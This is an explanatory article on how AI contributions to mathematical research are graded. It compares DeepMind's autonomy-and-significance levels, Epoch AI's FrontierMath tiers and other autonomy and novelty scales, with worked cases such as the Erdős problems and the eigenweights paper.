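# Grading what AI achieves in research: scales, verification, success rates and honest claims

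## What is being graded when AI research is given a level?

AI research levels are grades for what AI systems achieve in science and mathematics. A typical scale runs from reproducing known results to making landmark breakthroughs, and some come with a second scale for how much of the work the AI did. Several such scales appeared in 2026. The most explicit comes from Google DeepMind, where Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, proposed giving each AI-assisted result in mathematics separate grades for its importance and the AI's share in it.

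### Four questions in one headline

Suppose a company announces that its AI has solved a 50-year-old problem. A mathematician posed the problem in 1976, it concerns sets of whole numbers, and it is on a public list of unsolved questions. The AI wrote an eleven-page proof over a weekend. The announcement makes four claims, though it sounds like one, and the evidence for each is different.

Is the result correct? The proof may have a gap, or it may be valid but answer the wrong question, because the problem's 1976 wording was loose and one literal reading makes the problem trivial. This second failure is common. When Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, their program for drafting, checking and revising proofs, on a list of old problems, it produced dozens of valid proofs of statements that the problems' author plainly never meant.

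Another criterion is novelty, which means that the result, or at least the method, was absent from earlier literature. Somebody may have answered the 1976 question in 1981 without having heard of it. Something similar happened with one of the problems on Feng and colleagues' list. Its answer turned out to be in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have noticed what they had settled. Another problem was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 exam for choosing China's team of high-school competitors. The method can also be new when the result is not, as when an AI finds a new proof of something that people had already proved another way.

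Significance is how much a result matters to its field, whoever or whatever produced it. A "50-year-old problem" may be one that clever people have failed to solve for fifty years, but it may equally be one that almost nobody has tried. Feng and colleagues, writing about problems that their own company's system had just solved, concluded that many of the old ones had stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty".

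The last question is autonomy, the share of the essential content that came from the AI rather than from people. This share can be hard to judge. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT in October 2025 about a method for finding the lowest point of a function, which Yurii Nesterov had devised in 1983. Nobody had proved that the method always settles on the right answer. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained interesting steps. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the sound parts and fed them back with a new prompt. This produced a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result took a few more days. A headline could defensibly credit the solution of this 42-year-old problem to AI or to a mathematician with some help from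 software.

Correctness comes first among the four, because if a result is wrong there is nothing left to grade. A correct result can still rate high or low on each of the other three. For example, it can be new but unimportant, or important but mostly the work of humans.

### Proofs, and computers that check them

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but nobody has proved. "Open problem" is a slightly broader term for any precisely stated question with no known published answer, including questions that ask for a number or a construction. A problem may stay listed as open for decades because the list's keeper never read the journal that published the answer.

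A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by accepted rules from axioms (the agreed starting points) or from earlier results. A conjecture becomes a theorem once somebody proves it. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards holds for n = 0 through 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this. Proofs are rarely so easy to check, because a mistake can be in a single line of a long proof, and the reader has to be able to recognize it.

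Lean is a tool for this job. Its creator, De Moura (2025), describes it as an open-source programming language and proof assistant that gives machine-checkable proofs. Somebody first has to formalize the mathematics, which means rewriting the statement and its proof as code with every step explicit. A computer then checks each step. Mathlib, a shared library of formalized results, saves users from starting at the axioms each time.

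Formalizing a proof takes people a long time, even when everybody already accepts the proof. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), software engineers had been volunteering weekend hours to formalize the prime number theorem, a classical result on how primes thin out among large numbers. Participants at a workshop in June 2025 then spent five eight-hour days working through the rest.

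Lean deals with the first of the four questions, and even there a person has to confirm that the code states the intended problem. It does not assess significance, and can verify a statement as trivial as 17 plus 18 equals 35. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that a journal evaluates whether a paper's mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting, and that even with Lean, the second judgment is entirely up to mathematicians.

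### An achievement is not yet a capability

Even if the invented 1976 result passes on all four counts, it is still only one result. An achievement is something a system did once, on some problem, while a capability is what it does reliably, across problems that nobody picked afterwards because the system had solved them. News coverage easily slips from "AI solved this", which reports an achievement, to "AI can solve problems like this", which asserts a capability.

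The gap between them can be large. Feng and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that successes with their own system were rare. Several of their papers came from lucky outcomes in a wider testing effort, in which the AI made no progress by itself on most problems. Terence Tao, a mathematician who uses these tools extensively, described the general picture to Quanta Magazine as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Models have become much stronger since, but a list of successes still doesn't show how many attempts were made.

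A model's result also depends on how the test is run. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* pointed out that such models often generate many solutions and submit only the one they rate best, as if several students worked separately and handed in only the strongest paper. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organization could not validate the methods, including the amount of computing and any human involvement. The same model might therefore look strong or mediocre depending on how many tries it had and who chose among them.

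A single result can still be useful evidence. If a problem is so hard that luck is not a plausible explanation, one solution shows that the system can do something it could not do before, but not how often it can do it.

### Why anyone wanted a scale

Feng and colleagues estimate that perhaps only a handful of mathematicians in the world can judge a result on a typical research problem. Peer review in mathematics usually takes more than a year, and papers of over 100 pages are common. An announcement on social media reaches a very large audience within hours, and most of those readers could not tell a major advance from a trivial one even if they knew the proof was correct.

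First Proof demonstrated the problem on a small scale. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, whose answers they had found but not yet published, and gave AI systems about a week to solve them. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that claimed solutions flooded the organizers' inboxes within days. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, said that a model will produce a solution 90 percent of the time and sound confident about it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked over many of the circulating proofs and found most of them bogus, though a few might be right. Most of the people submitting them lacked the expertise to tell which were correct.

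Experts still have to read the proof and decide what it is worth, but a scale is meant to let them attach a label that a journalist or civil servant can use without repeating the work. Feng and colleagues proposed their scale after talking with mathematicians, who wanted openness about both the AI's role and the technical importance of the results. How good the label is depends on who assigned it, because a company can grade its own results generously and two honest experts can disagree.

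### The model: levels of driving automation

Feng and colleagues took the idea from cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers, now SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation in a standard that it first issued in 2014. The current revision is SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels run from Level 0 (no driving automation) through driver assistance, partial, conditional and high automation to Level 5 (full driving automation). The important step is between Levels 2 and 3. According to SAE International's *Automated driving*, a summary of the original standard, a human driver watches the road up to Level 2, and the system does from Level 3. One of the summary's stated aims was to end confusion in engineering, law, the media and public discussion. The US Department of Transportation and the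 United Nations adopted the levels, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*.

Two easily overlooked details of the standard carry over well to research. The levels describe the role that the design assigns to the driver and to the system, not how well either performs it. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is negligent but still has the role of driver. A level also belongs to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip.

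AI systems vary in the same way from task to task. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a language model for mathematics and search, rates how independently AI worked at each stage of building such models. On a five-level scale, AI reached the fourth level for running experiments and the second for designing the model's architecture. The report recommends against giving the whole process a single grade, which would have hidden this difference.

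The analogy with driving weakens when it comes to what the work is for. Somebody chooses a car journey's destination beforehand, and arriving safely is success, so who did the driving is a large part of what a regulator needs to know. Research goals differ enormously in value, and it is often unclear until later whether a project has reached its goal. A scale of autonomy measures neither of these things. Ross King, who helped build Adam, a laboratory robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes, uses a six-level scale of scientific autonomy in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). He insists on reporting autonomy separately from reliability and from the importance of discoveries, because a Level 3 system may find something important and a Level 5 system may produce work that is trivial or wrong.

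Even autonomy may need more than one scale, because a system can run every experiment without help and still leave all the scientific judgment to people. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, records separately who selects the problem and who decides whether the evidence is good enough.

### Why mathematics came first

Mathematicians almost all agree on the axioms and on which deductions are valid, so they can settle disputes over correctness. A laboratory claim, by contrast, rests on measurements that may be noisy, and other laboratories may need months to repeat them. Mathematics is therefore the easiest field in which to settle the question of correctness and concentrate on the other three.

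Mathematics also has public lists of open problems. The one that matters most for AI is the Erdős problems, the many questions left behind by the prolific Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom started erdosproblems.com in 2023 to catalogue them and track their solutions. By Feng and colleagues' count, the site had 1,179 problems in early 2026 and marked 483 of them as solved. Some are central questions in number theory or combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), and others are minor curiosities that perhaps only a few people have ever thought about.

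The list's size is a great advantage because a researcher can run a system on hundreds of problems and count the failures, but the problems are uneven. Carlo Pagano, who worked on them with the DeepMind team, told Scientific American that they are "not great in some sense" and that AI needs testing on questions of broader interest. "Erdős problem solved" is therefore close to meaningless as a measure of significance until somebody gives the problem's number and an expert explains how much it mattered.

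### From literature search to the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney, soon joined by Mark Sellke of OpenAI, used ChatGPT to find forgotten published solutions to ten Erdős problems. By February 2026 AI systems had solved more than half of the First Proof questions with varying amounts of human help, but Scientific American still judged AI to be nowhere near solving major open problems. On August 12 Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had made significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, but had not proved the hypothesis itself. On November 20, 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The community statement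 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

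## How does the two-axis scale for mathematics work?

The Autonomous Mathematics Research Levels give each result a letter for the AI's share of the work and a number for how much the result matters. "A2", for example, means that the AI produced essentially all of the mathematics and that a research journal could publish the result. Feng and colleagues proposed the scale in February 2026 and revised their paper in March. They graded only results that Google's own AI had contributed to. They called the scale a starting point and wrote that any lasting standard would have to come from mathematicians.

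Most of the AI contributions came from Aletheia, which runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. A generator drafts a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, and a verifier checks it for flaws. The verifier approves a sound solution, sends one with small faults to a reviser, and returns a badly flawed one to the generator to start over. This continues until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. Feng and colleagues separated checking from drafting because the model could spot mistakes in a finished answer that it had missed while writing it. Aletheia therefore often reports that it failed. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60 percent, but more than 82 percent of those answers were right.

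### The letter: how much the AI did

H means "primarily human", where people produced the core mathematics and the AI did minor jobs, such as searching the literature or writing routine proofs that the human author could have supplied. C means collaboration, where people and the AI each contributed something essential. A means "essentially autonomous", where the AI generated all the core mathematics and no person intervened in an essential way.

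At Level A, people can still pose the question, correct small inaccuracies and write the paper, and they remain responsible for its contents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes a stronger kind of autonomy, in which an AI pursues discoveries that it finds interesting, whether or not people care about them. On the scale that King uses, a Level 4 system at least formulates its own subsidiary questions. Level A requires neither, so an AI can earn it by answering a question that somebody copied from a list.

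This difference in definition matters in arguments about what AI has done. In April 2026, two months after Feng and colleagues put five results at Level A, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* still found no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, apart from computer searches through a predetermined space. The two positions may be compatible, depending on whether "on its own" includes deciding what to look for.

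Suppose a mathematician gets the key idea for a proof while chatting with an AI, but the AI makes no real mathematical contribution. Feng and colleagues would give the result an H, even if the research would never have happened without the conversation, because the letter records only who supplied the mathematics.

This works for a single insight, but it is harder to apply to a long exchange. Two careful graders could easily disagree about the set theory paper *$\mathfrak{d}=\omega_1$ implies $\mathfrak{a}=\omega_1$* (2026). Its author spent several weeks passing parts of the argument to Claude and GPT models, which checked them, searched for counterexamples and suggested corrections. The author claims the two main combinatorial ideas, which suggests an H, but also writes that the paper would not exist without the AI systems and that the human and AI contributions "cannot be precisely separated",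 which sounds more like a C.

Some authors give more detail than a single letter can. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), on work with an AI system called Co-Scientist, has a table that traces each of the paper's ideas. For one theorem, the AI suggested the approach and a mathematician added missing hypotheses and the final proof. The numerical plots involved no AI. A table like this is much more informative than "C", but it is too long for a headline.

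### The number: how much the result matters

The second axis has five levels, and it is supposed to ignore how the result came about.

Level 0, "negligible novelty", covers results that would suit an Olympiad contest or an exercise for PhD students. Level 1, "minor novelty", covers new results whose techniques and originality fall short of a professional research paper. Level 2, "publication grade", covers results that a reputable research journal could publish after normal peer review, excluding journals for students or expository articles.

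Level 3 is a "major advance", at the highest level of typical human results. The reference point is publication in one of the five leading general-interest journals: *Acta Mathematica*, *Annals of Mathematics*, *Inventiones Mathematicae*, *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* and *Publications Mathématiques de l'IHÉS*. Level 4 is a once-in-a-generation "landmark breakthrough". Feng and colleagues suggest as examples Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with help from Richard Taylor, and Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

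The names of the two lowest levels are a little misleading because they describe novelty, while the axis is meant to measure significance. A Level 0 result can be new, in that nobody had published it, but the method is so standard, or the step from known results so short, that a specialist would learn almost nothing from it.

### The original grades

Feng and colleagues placed nine results on the grid: four answers to Erdős problems and five research papers.

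| Significance | H: primarily human | C: collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: landmark breakthrough | none | none | none |
| 3: major advance | none | none | none |
| 2: publication grade | Arithmetic volumes; robust decision processes | Independent sets; generalization of Erdős problem 1051 | Eigenweights |
| 1: minor novelty | none | none | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 0: negligible novelty | none | none | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |

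The numbers run up the side and the letters across the top, so a high number does not imply much autonomy. One news site mistakenly merged the two axes in its coverage of the announcement, reporting that Level 0 meant primarily human, Level 1 collaboration and Level 2 essentially autonomous.

The four Erdős solutions earned an A because people corrected only minor inaccuracies in them. Mathematicians also had to pick them out of many answers that were wrong or beside the point, but the letter grade doesn't reflect this work. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain the low numbers. The answer to problem 652 follows immediately from existing results in the literature. On problems 654 and 1040, Aletheia answered only one of several questions. Some of the solutions were at the level of exercises for graduate students, which is almost exactly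 the criterion for Level 0.

Problem 1051 is a bit better. The question is whether certain infinite sums that converge very quickly must be irrational. Earlier mathematicians had studied closely related problems but had not settled this one, and Aletheia's solution did not obviously follow any of their arguments. The team called the problem "slightly non-trivial" and of mild wider interest, so it got A1. The team's experts judged that neither this solution nor any of the others would make a research paper by itself.

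The text of the revised paper also puts problem 935 at A0, but the grid omits it and another table lists it as an independent rediscovery, which means that Aletheia's solution was correct but somebody had already published one. Feng and colleagues left problem 397 off the grid because it was also a rediscovery, so 935 should have no grade either. The A0 is probably left over from January, when they counted 935 among five new solutions; by February they counted only four. A grade may therefore have to be withdrawn if somebody finds an earlier published solution.

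### The eigenweights paper and its human parent

The only A2 takes some explaining, because it answers a question that came out of one of the H2 papers. Feng, Yun and Zhang (2026), in *Arithmetic volumes of moduli stacks of Shtukas*, study a kind of volume for some very abstract geometric spaces. In a simple case, and leaving out some easier factors, their formula multiplies together several zeta functions (relatives of the one in the Riemann hypothesis):

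ζ(ε₁s + d₁) × ζ(ε₂s + d₂) × … × ζ(εₙs + dₙ)

It then differentiates the product one or more times and sets s to 0. The numbers d₁ to dₙ come from the symmetry group involved and are well known. The numbers ε₁ to εₙ are the eigenweights. Each one controls how fast its zeta function changes as s changes, so the formula can't give an actual volume without them. The three mathematicians worked out the eigenweights in a number of examples but had no general method.

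The three mathematicians already knew the values of one family of eigenweights, which went into an internal benchmark at Google. At first, no model could find the values. A later model, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, found them, and the mathematicians liked its proof so much that they replaced their own with it. Their paper is still H2, because the AI's part is a small portion of its roughly 75 pages and the mathematicians could have supplied that part themselves, as they already had.

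A person then gave Aletheia the general problem in three requests, asking for the eigenweights of one family of symmetry groups, then of a second and a third. Each time, it returned a fully correct solution. It used algebraic combinatorics, which was unfamiliar to the three mathematicians, to connect the eigenweights to the ways of permuting a set of objects. Tony Feng, who is also first author of the paper that proposed the scale, wrote up the result in *Eigenweights for arithmetic Hirzebruch Proportionality* (2026). He says it determines the eigenweights for all the classical groups, a standard collection that includes rotations. The grade includes an A because people contributed only the questions and the exposition. Aletheia's loop also seems to have mattered, because Deep Think without it failed on all three requests, with the same underlying model and a similar amount of computing.

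The A applies to this calculation and not to the theory behind it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) does not make this distinction and credits Aletheia with everything "from problem understanding and theory construction to final calculations". But Feng, Yun and Zhang had built most of the theory. They had defined the eigenweights, proved the formula that needs them and identified the missing cases. The grade supports the claim that the AI answered a hard question within a human theory.

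### The collaborations, and an H that flatters the humans

One of the two C2 papers, by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, concerns independent sets, which are selections of points in a network, no two of which are directly connected. Physicists use them to model gas molecules that repel their neighbors. Gemini Deep Think first proved an inequality that Lee and Seo needed to extend a known bound. For a harder version with two types of molecule, Aletheia produced an outline with the main ideas and several key intermediate statements, and the two mathematicians turned it into a complete proof. In places they kept only the AI's statement and found a simpler proof themselves. Feng and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual arrangement, in which people plan the work and give the AI small technical tasks. Both arrangements can earn a C, which requires only that the human and AI contributions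 were both essential.

The other C2 paper began with Erdős problem 1051. After Aletheia solved the original problem, mathematicians proved a broader version and asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". Gemini Deep Think proposed one, with a rough argument but no rigorous proof. The mathematicians weakened one of its assumptions, proved the resulting theorem and found examples showing that it was best possible. The problem therefore appears on the grid as both A1 and C2, because the human work that raised the result to Level 2 also changed the letter from A to C.

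The second H2 paper is about robust Markov decision processes, which model a series of choices when even the odds are uncertain. Computer scientists in Austria had shown that an algorithm always runs fast if a statement in number theory is true. They asked number theorists for help, and Carlo Pagano proved a version of the statement strong enough to show that the algorithm is fast. Several colleagues found variations on his argument. Aletheia then found its own argument, which gave a sharper bound than any person or other AI had managed, and the published paper uses that argument.

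This still counts as H because the number theory is a minor part of the paper and the human authors could have supplied a sufficient version of it, though apparently not the best one. An H grade can therefore hide a step at which the AI beat everyone who had tried. For evidence of what these systems can do, the H papers are probably worth reading as well as those in the A column.

### Why Level 2 is so wide

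Mathematicians have never been good at ranking one another's papers, and Feng and colleagues wanted to avoid a dispute over it. They made the levels coarse enough that the scale divides ordinary human research at only one point, the top five journals. They chose five because there is near-universal agreement on which journals those are. A longer or shorter list would be contentious, as would a ranking within the five.

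The drawback is that Level 2 covers the vast majority of papers that professional mathematicians write, from very minor ones to extremely influential ones. A grade of 2 is therefore easy to defend but not very informative. Feng and colleagues consider their own five Level 2 papers "very spread out in significance and difficulty", but the grid can't show which are better.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives some idea of where the eigenweights paper belongs in this range. It sorts the year's AI results under headings instead of using the DeepMind codes, and lists the paper under "small research results", separate from "publishable and important results". On the DeepMind scale, the paper is publication grade, and so is any result under the second heading that falls short of a top-five journal.

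The research has also moved on, much as it would have after a decent human paper. In April 2026, *Arithmetic volume of Shtukas and Langlands duality* (Wang and Wei, 2026) extended the volume formula to a much larger class of cases and gave a single description of the eigenweights that works for all of them. Its explicit formulas are more elementary than the AI's, some of which require large tables of data about permutations. The AI had answered a real question correctly, and within three months Wang and Wei had found a better way to understand the answer. Feng, Yun and Zhang had announced in January that Wang was working on this, so the new paper would presumably have appeared without the AI's result. Level 2 seems right for the AI's paper, though the level also covers papers that nobody ever cites.

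Splitting the level into three or four would be more informative, but it would also bring back the arguments that a broad level was meant to avoid. For a scale aimed at the public, putting a short expert explanation next to the code seems better than adding more codes.

### Why A2 does not mean parity

Feng and colleagues warn against concluding that an AI is as good as a professional mathematician because it has written the mathematics for a publishable paper and earned a C2 or A2. They point out that Level 2 is wide, so an AI can reach the bottom of it without being able to do most of what lies above.

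Another reason is that a mathematician's reputation rests on a body of work and on the choice of what to work on, and a single A2 from a testing effort that mostly failed is no evidence about either. The early autonomous results were also short and elementary compared with human papers. They seemed to succeed through clever technical manipulation or very broad knowledge more than through what mathematicians would call creativity, though Feng and colleagues admit that this judgment is subjective.

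Some of these observations are now out of date, but an A2 does not imply parity, no matter when it was awarded.

### Waiting for the journals

In February 2026 the top two rows of the grid were empty. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, claimed no results at Level 3 or 4. Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result, by anyone, that came close to the standard of the top five journals.

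The scale would have been slow to record a major advance. A Level 2 result only has to be publishable, so an expert can award the grade by predicting whether a journal would accept it. All five papers at that level were still at the submission stage when they were graded. Level 3 requires actual publication. Taken literally, this means a major advance stays below Level 3 until one of five journals has accepted it, which will often take more than a year.

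This became a practical problem in May, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The next day, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described the result as the first AI proof that would probably appear in the top mathematics journal if humans had done it alone. Liu reports that many mathematicians thought it worthy of a journal such as the *Annals* because the method was so new. These were also predictions, but they were reasonable, and anyone grading a result in the year it appears has to rely on predictions like them.

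The words "if humans had done it alone" raise a deeper difficulty, because who or what did the work doesn't affect a result's level on the scale but may well matter to editors. They may want human authors who can answer for the paper, as Feng and colleagues do. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts under the company's name, with no human authors. Some important work may also not be written as a conventional paper. The Riemann hypothesis proof, for example, came out as Lean code with a short explanatory note. A more workable criterion for Level 3 would be that experts in the field judge that the result meets the standard of those journals, whether or not anyone submits it.

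In other fields, journals are not much use even as a standard. The same DeepMind announcement covered AI-assisted work on 18 research problems, from algorithms and machine learning to economics and the physics of cosmic strings. Luong and Mirrokni gave none of this work a level, explaining that computer science moves quickly and publishes mainly through conferences. Instead, they reported that about half the papers were aimed at strong conferences and that most of the rest would be submitted to journals later.

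## What do the other scales measure?

Other scales use some of the same words and numbers as Google DeepMind's but measure different things. In the most similar one, mathematicians grade a problem's importance before anyone has solved it.

### Significance, graded in advance

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, launched the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems in early 2026 with 14 unsolved problems and expanded it to 50 in July. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that can check a proposed answer without anyone reading a proof. The launch announcement, *FrontierMath*, describes the benchmark as essentially a "preregistration" of how interesting the problems are. Grading the problems' interest beforehand makes it harder to raise or lower a grade because an AI succeeded.

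There are four tiers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines them mostly by who would care about a solution:

- Moderately interesting: somebody posed the problem at least ten years ago and at least two independent teams have worked on it, but no large research program treats it as urgent.
- Solid result: solving problems like this would be a good standard of everyday work for a strong specialist, though few people outside the subfield would notice.
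- Major advance: the typical person in a broad area, such as number theory, would probably make time to understand at least the outline of the solution.
- Breakthrough: the typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be one of the best results of the year.

Working mathematicians propose most of the problems and rate them. An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, then reviews the submissions. When a problem could plausibly fit more than one tier, Epoch chooses the lower one, because downgrading a problem after an AI had solved it would be disappointing.

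Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* shows the survey used to rate a problem that asks for a polynomial whose roots have a particular symmetry group, called M23. Epoch's own staff filled in this survey. They estimated that about 100 mathematicians knew the problem well, that 5 to 10 had seriously tried it, and that an expert would need 3 to 12 months to solve it. They expected a solution to be "a major advance in a subfield" and to appear in a strong specialty journal. The DeepMind scale from Feng and colleagues also has a level called "major advance", but it requires one of the five leading general journals. The same solution could therefore be a major advance for Epoch but only publication grade on the DeepMind scale.

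Grading in advance has a weakness, because it rates the problem and the solution may fall short of what people hoped for. Epoch AI listed several ways this could happen. An obscure paper may already contain most of the solution, a company may use a month of supercomputer time on a search that needs little insight, or a verifier may accept something weaker than the contributor intended. In the editorial board's comments in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Litt says that many of the problems, including those that require a new record, can only really be evaluated in retrospect. Bloom adds that a solution's importance may take years or decades to become evident.

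The need for a verifier also restricts which problems can be on the list. Most of them ask for a specific object or an algorithm. Romik points out that a verifier could check a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof, so the most famous AI result of 2026 could never have had a tier. The announcement's example of a "breakthrough" problem asked for an algorithm to decide whether passing a knot's string through itself once is enough to untie it. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch removed this problem in July because the verifier could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

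### Autonomy, and four meanings of "Level 4"

Epoch's tiers grade the value of the work regardless of who did it, and a separate label records whether AI, humans or both solved the problem. King's scale of scientific autonomy grades the role a system plays in research, not the value of that research.

At Level 0, the AI is an ordinary tool that does the calculations people request. At Level 1, it performs one bounded task, such as analyzing a dataset. A Level 2 system links several tasks and may propose hypotheses, but people repeatedly step in to select, approve and pass on information. A Level 3 system carries out the full cycle of choosing experiments, running them, analyzing the results and updating its model, within a question and a range of experiments that people have defined. Level 4 covers a whole research program in a broad domain. A Level 5 system identifies important problems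 and invents new concepts and methods, with no human intervention in the discovery process.

Eve, a laboratory robot that followed Adam, fits Level 3. It used the results of one round of drug screening to choose the next, but only from tests that people had set up, with targets they had fixed.

King's rule of reporting autonomy separately from reliability and significance also covers capability (how well the system performs), generality (how many domains it works in), scale (how many hypotheses, experiments and laboratories it coordinates) and the risk if it fails or somebody misuses it. One reason for the rule is that the autonomy level describes how people operate a system, not how good it is. A laboratory may keep a very capable system under close supervision for safety or legal reasons, which gives it a low level. The rule is sound, but seven separate ratings are a lot for a press release,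 and the autonomy level is the one most likely to appear in the headline.

A company that announces a "Level 4 AI researcher" needs to name the scale, because autonomy scales number their levels differently. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), Level 4 is the top level, yet a human researcher still brings the idea and outlines a plan, and the AI fills in the details and runs the experiments. Level 4 is also the top level in *AutoResearch AI* (2026), but there it means autonomous research, in which the AI controls the workflow, does the work and has the authority to validate results. King's Level 4 requires a system to formulate subsidiary questions of its own. In *ZGCM-1*, a Level 4 system plans and works independently toward objectives that people set.

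### Can a system create new concepts?

A system could run a research program without help and still produce only variations on existing ideas. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) ranks systems by the kind of novelty they can create. It distinguishes searching for answers within a given framework from changing the framework, which consists of the concepts available for expressing an answer and the criteria for judging it. Much earlier, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separated combining familiar ideas and exploring a space of possibilities from transforming the space itself, in an account that *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) summarizes.

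Cao and Yang imagine a model that has never been exposed to mathematics and is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. They ask whether it would invent the concept of number, store it and reuse it later. They say that no current system does this.

They also give a formal test for whether a new concept π is worth having. Take a family of problems. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to problem f that the system can find within a fixed search budget, or infinity if it finds none. Let L′(f) be the same length once the concept is available, and L(π) the length of the concept's own definition. The first condition is:

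L(π) + sum of L′(f) < sum of L(f)

This means that the shorter solutions save more than defining the concept adds. The second condition is that some problems that were unsolvable within the budget become solvable. Taken literally, the second condition makes the first almost redundant, because if even one problem starts out unsolvable, the right-hand side is infinite. The inequality then holds whenever the concept makes every problem in the family solvable, however long the solutions are. Still, the conditions are clearly meant to require that a concept help with a whole family of problems and not just one.

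The scale has four levels. L0 systems, such as ordinary chat assistants, answer directly without a loop for improving their answers. L1 systems propose candidates, score them with a fixed test and improve them. Cao and Yang's examples include FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google systems that evolve computer programs. L2 systems can also extend their concepts or search across hypotheses and research plans, but people still supply the domain and the standard of success. Examples are DreamCoder, which turns recurring pieces of its programs into reusable functions, and The AI Scientist, which produces machine-learning papers. Cao and Yang place no system at L3, where a system would invent concepts, reuse them in other areas and revise its own criteria of success.

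A higher level doesn't mean better results. Cao and Yang say that AI's headline discoveries come overwhelmingly from L0 and L1, where a fixed test that is easy to run lets a system try a huge number of candidates. Systems that automate the whole route to a manuscript would be L2, and King describes their insights as largely incremental.

Cao and Yang's assessment dates from July 2026, before the autumn's proofs, but those proofs do not clearly change it. For *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) used AI to read the arguments for 38 of the 372 problem families in OpenAI's October release and grade the devices in each proof as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear. The AI graded several as new, meaning that it found no precedent, but Xie found no foundational theory comparable to the great frameworks of modern geometry. These grades are provisional because some of the literature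 searches were incomplete and nobody has independently validated the grades. Even if they are right, a new device in the proof of a famous conjecture does not make a system L3, because people had already judged the problem worth solving and decided what would count as a solution.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) has a similar scale for counterexamples. The lowest grade is for objects that any specialist would try, and the highest is for "genuinely novel" ones. A fresh copy of the model that found the counterexample assigns the grade. The copy did not take part in the search, but it presumably has the same gaps in its coverage of the literature as the original.

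Human graders may also find it hard to tell a new concept from a recombination of old ones. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that when AI systems have chosen what to look for, they have essentially always found new examples of known kinds of object. But it leaves open what makes a kind of object genuinely new, since every definition is built from existing ones. L3 is probably easier to recognize years later, once it is clear whether anyone uses the concept.

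### Formal reasoning and other older ladders

*Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, December 2024) also borrows the idea of levels from self-driving cars. Its scale for theorem proving starts at Level 0, checking formal proofs, which Lean and similar programs already did. Level 1 systems suggest useful definitions and steps. Level 2 systems are procedures that people write to prove narrow classes of statement, and Level 3 systems prove simple theorems in any area. Level 4 systems plan and carry out a formalization project, including choosing the definitions. Level 5 systems solve problems and discover mathematics beyond the human level. The paper has separate scales for translating mathematics into formal code and for checked reasoning in ordinary language.

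The 2024 paper called Level 5 "categorically out of reach" for the systems of the time. Less than two years later, Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The scale has no separate axis for human help, so it can't measure exactly what Claude achieved there.

Yang and colleagues also expected AI to make its discoveries in formal systems, because checking them would otherwise take too much work. They were right about the work involved, but people have published informal results anyway. Aletheia writes in ordinary prose, and Xie notes that most of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release have no Lean version.

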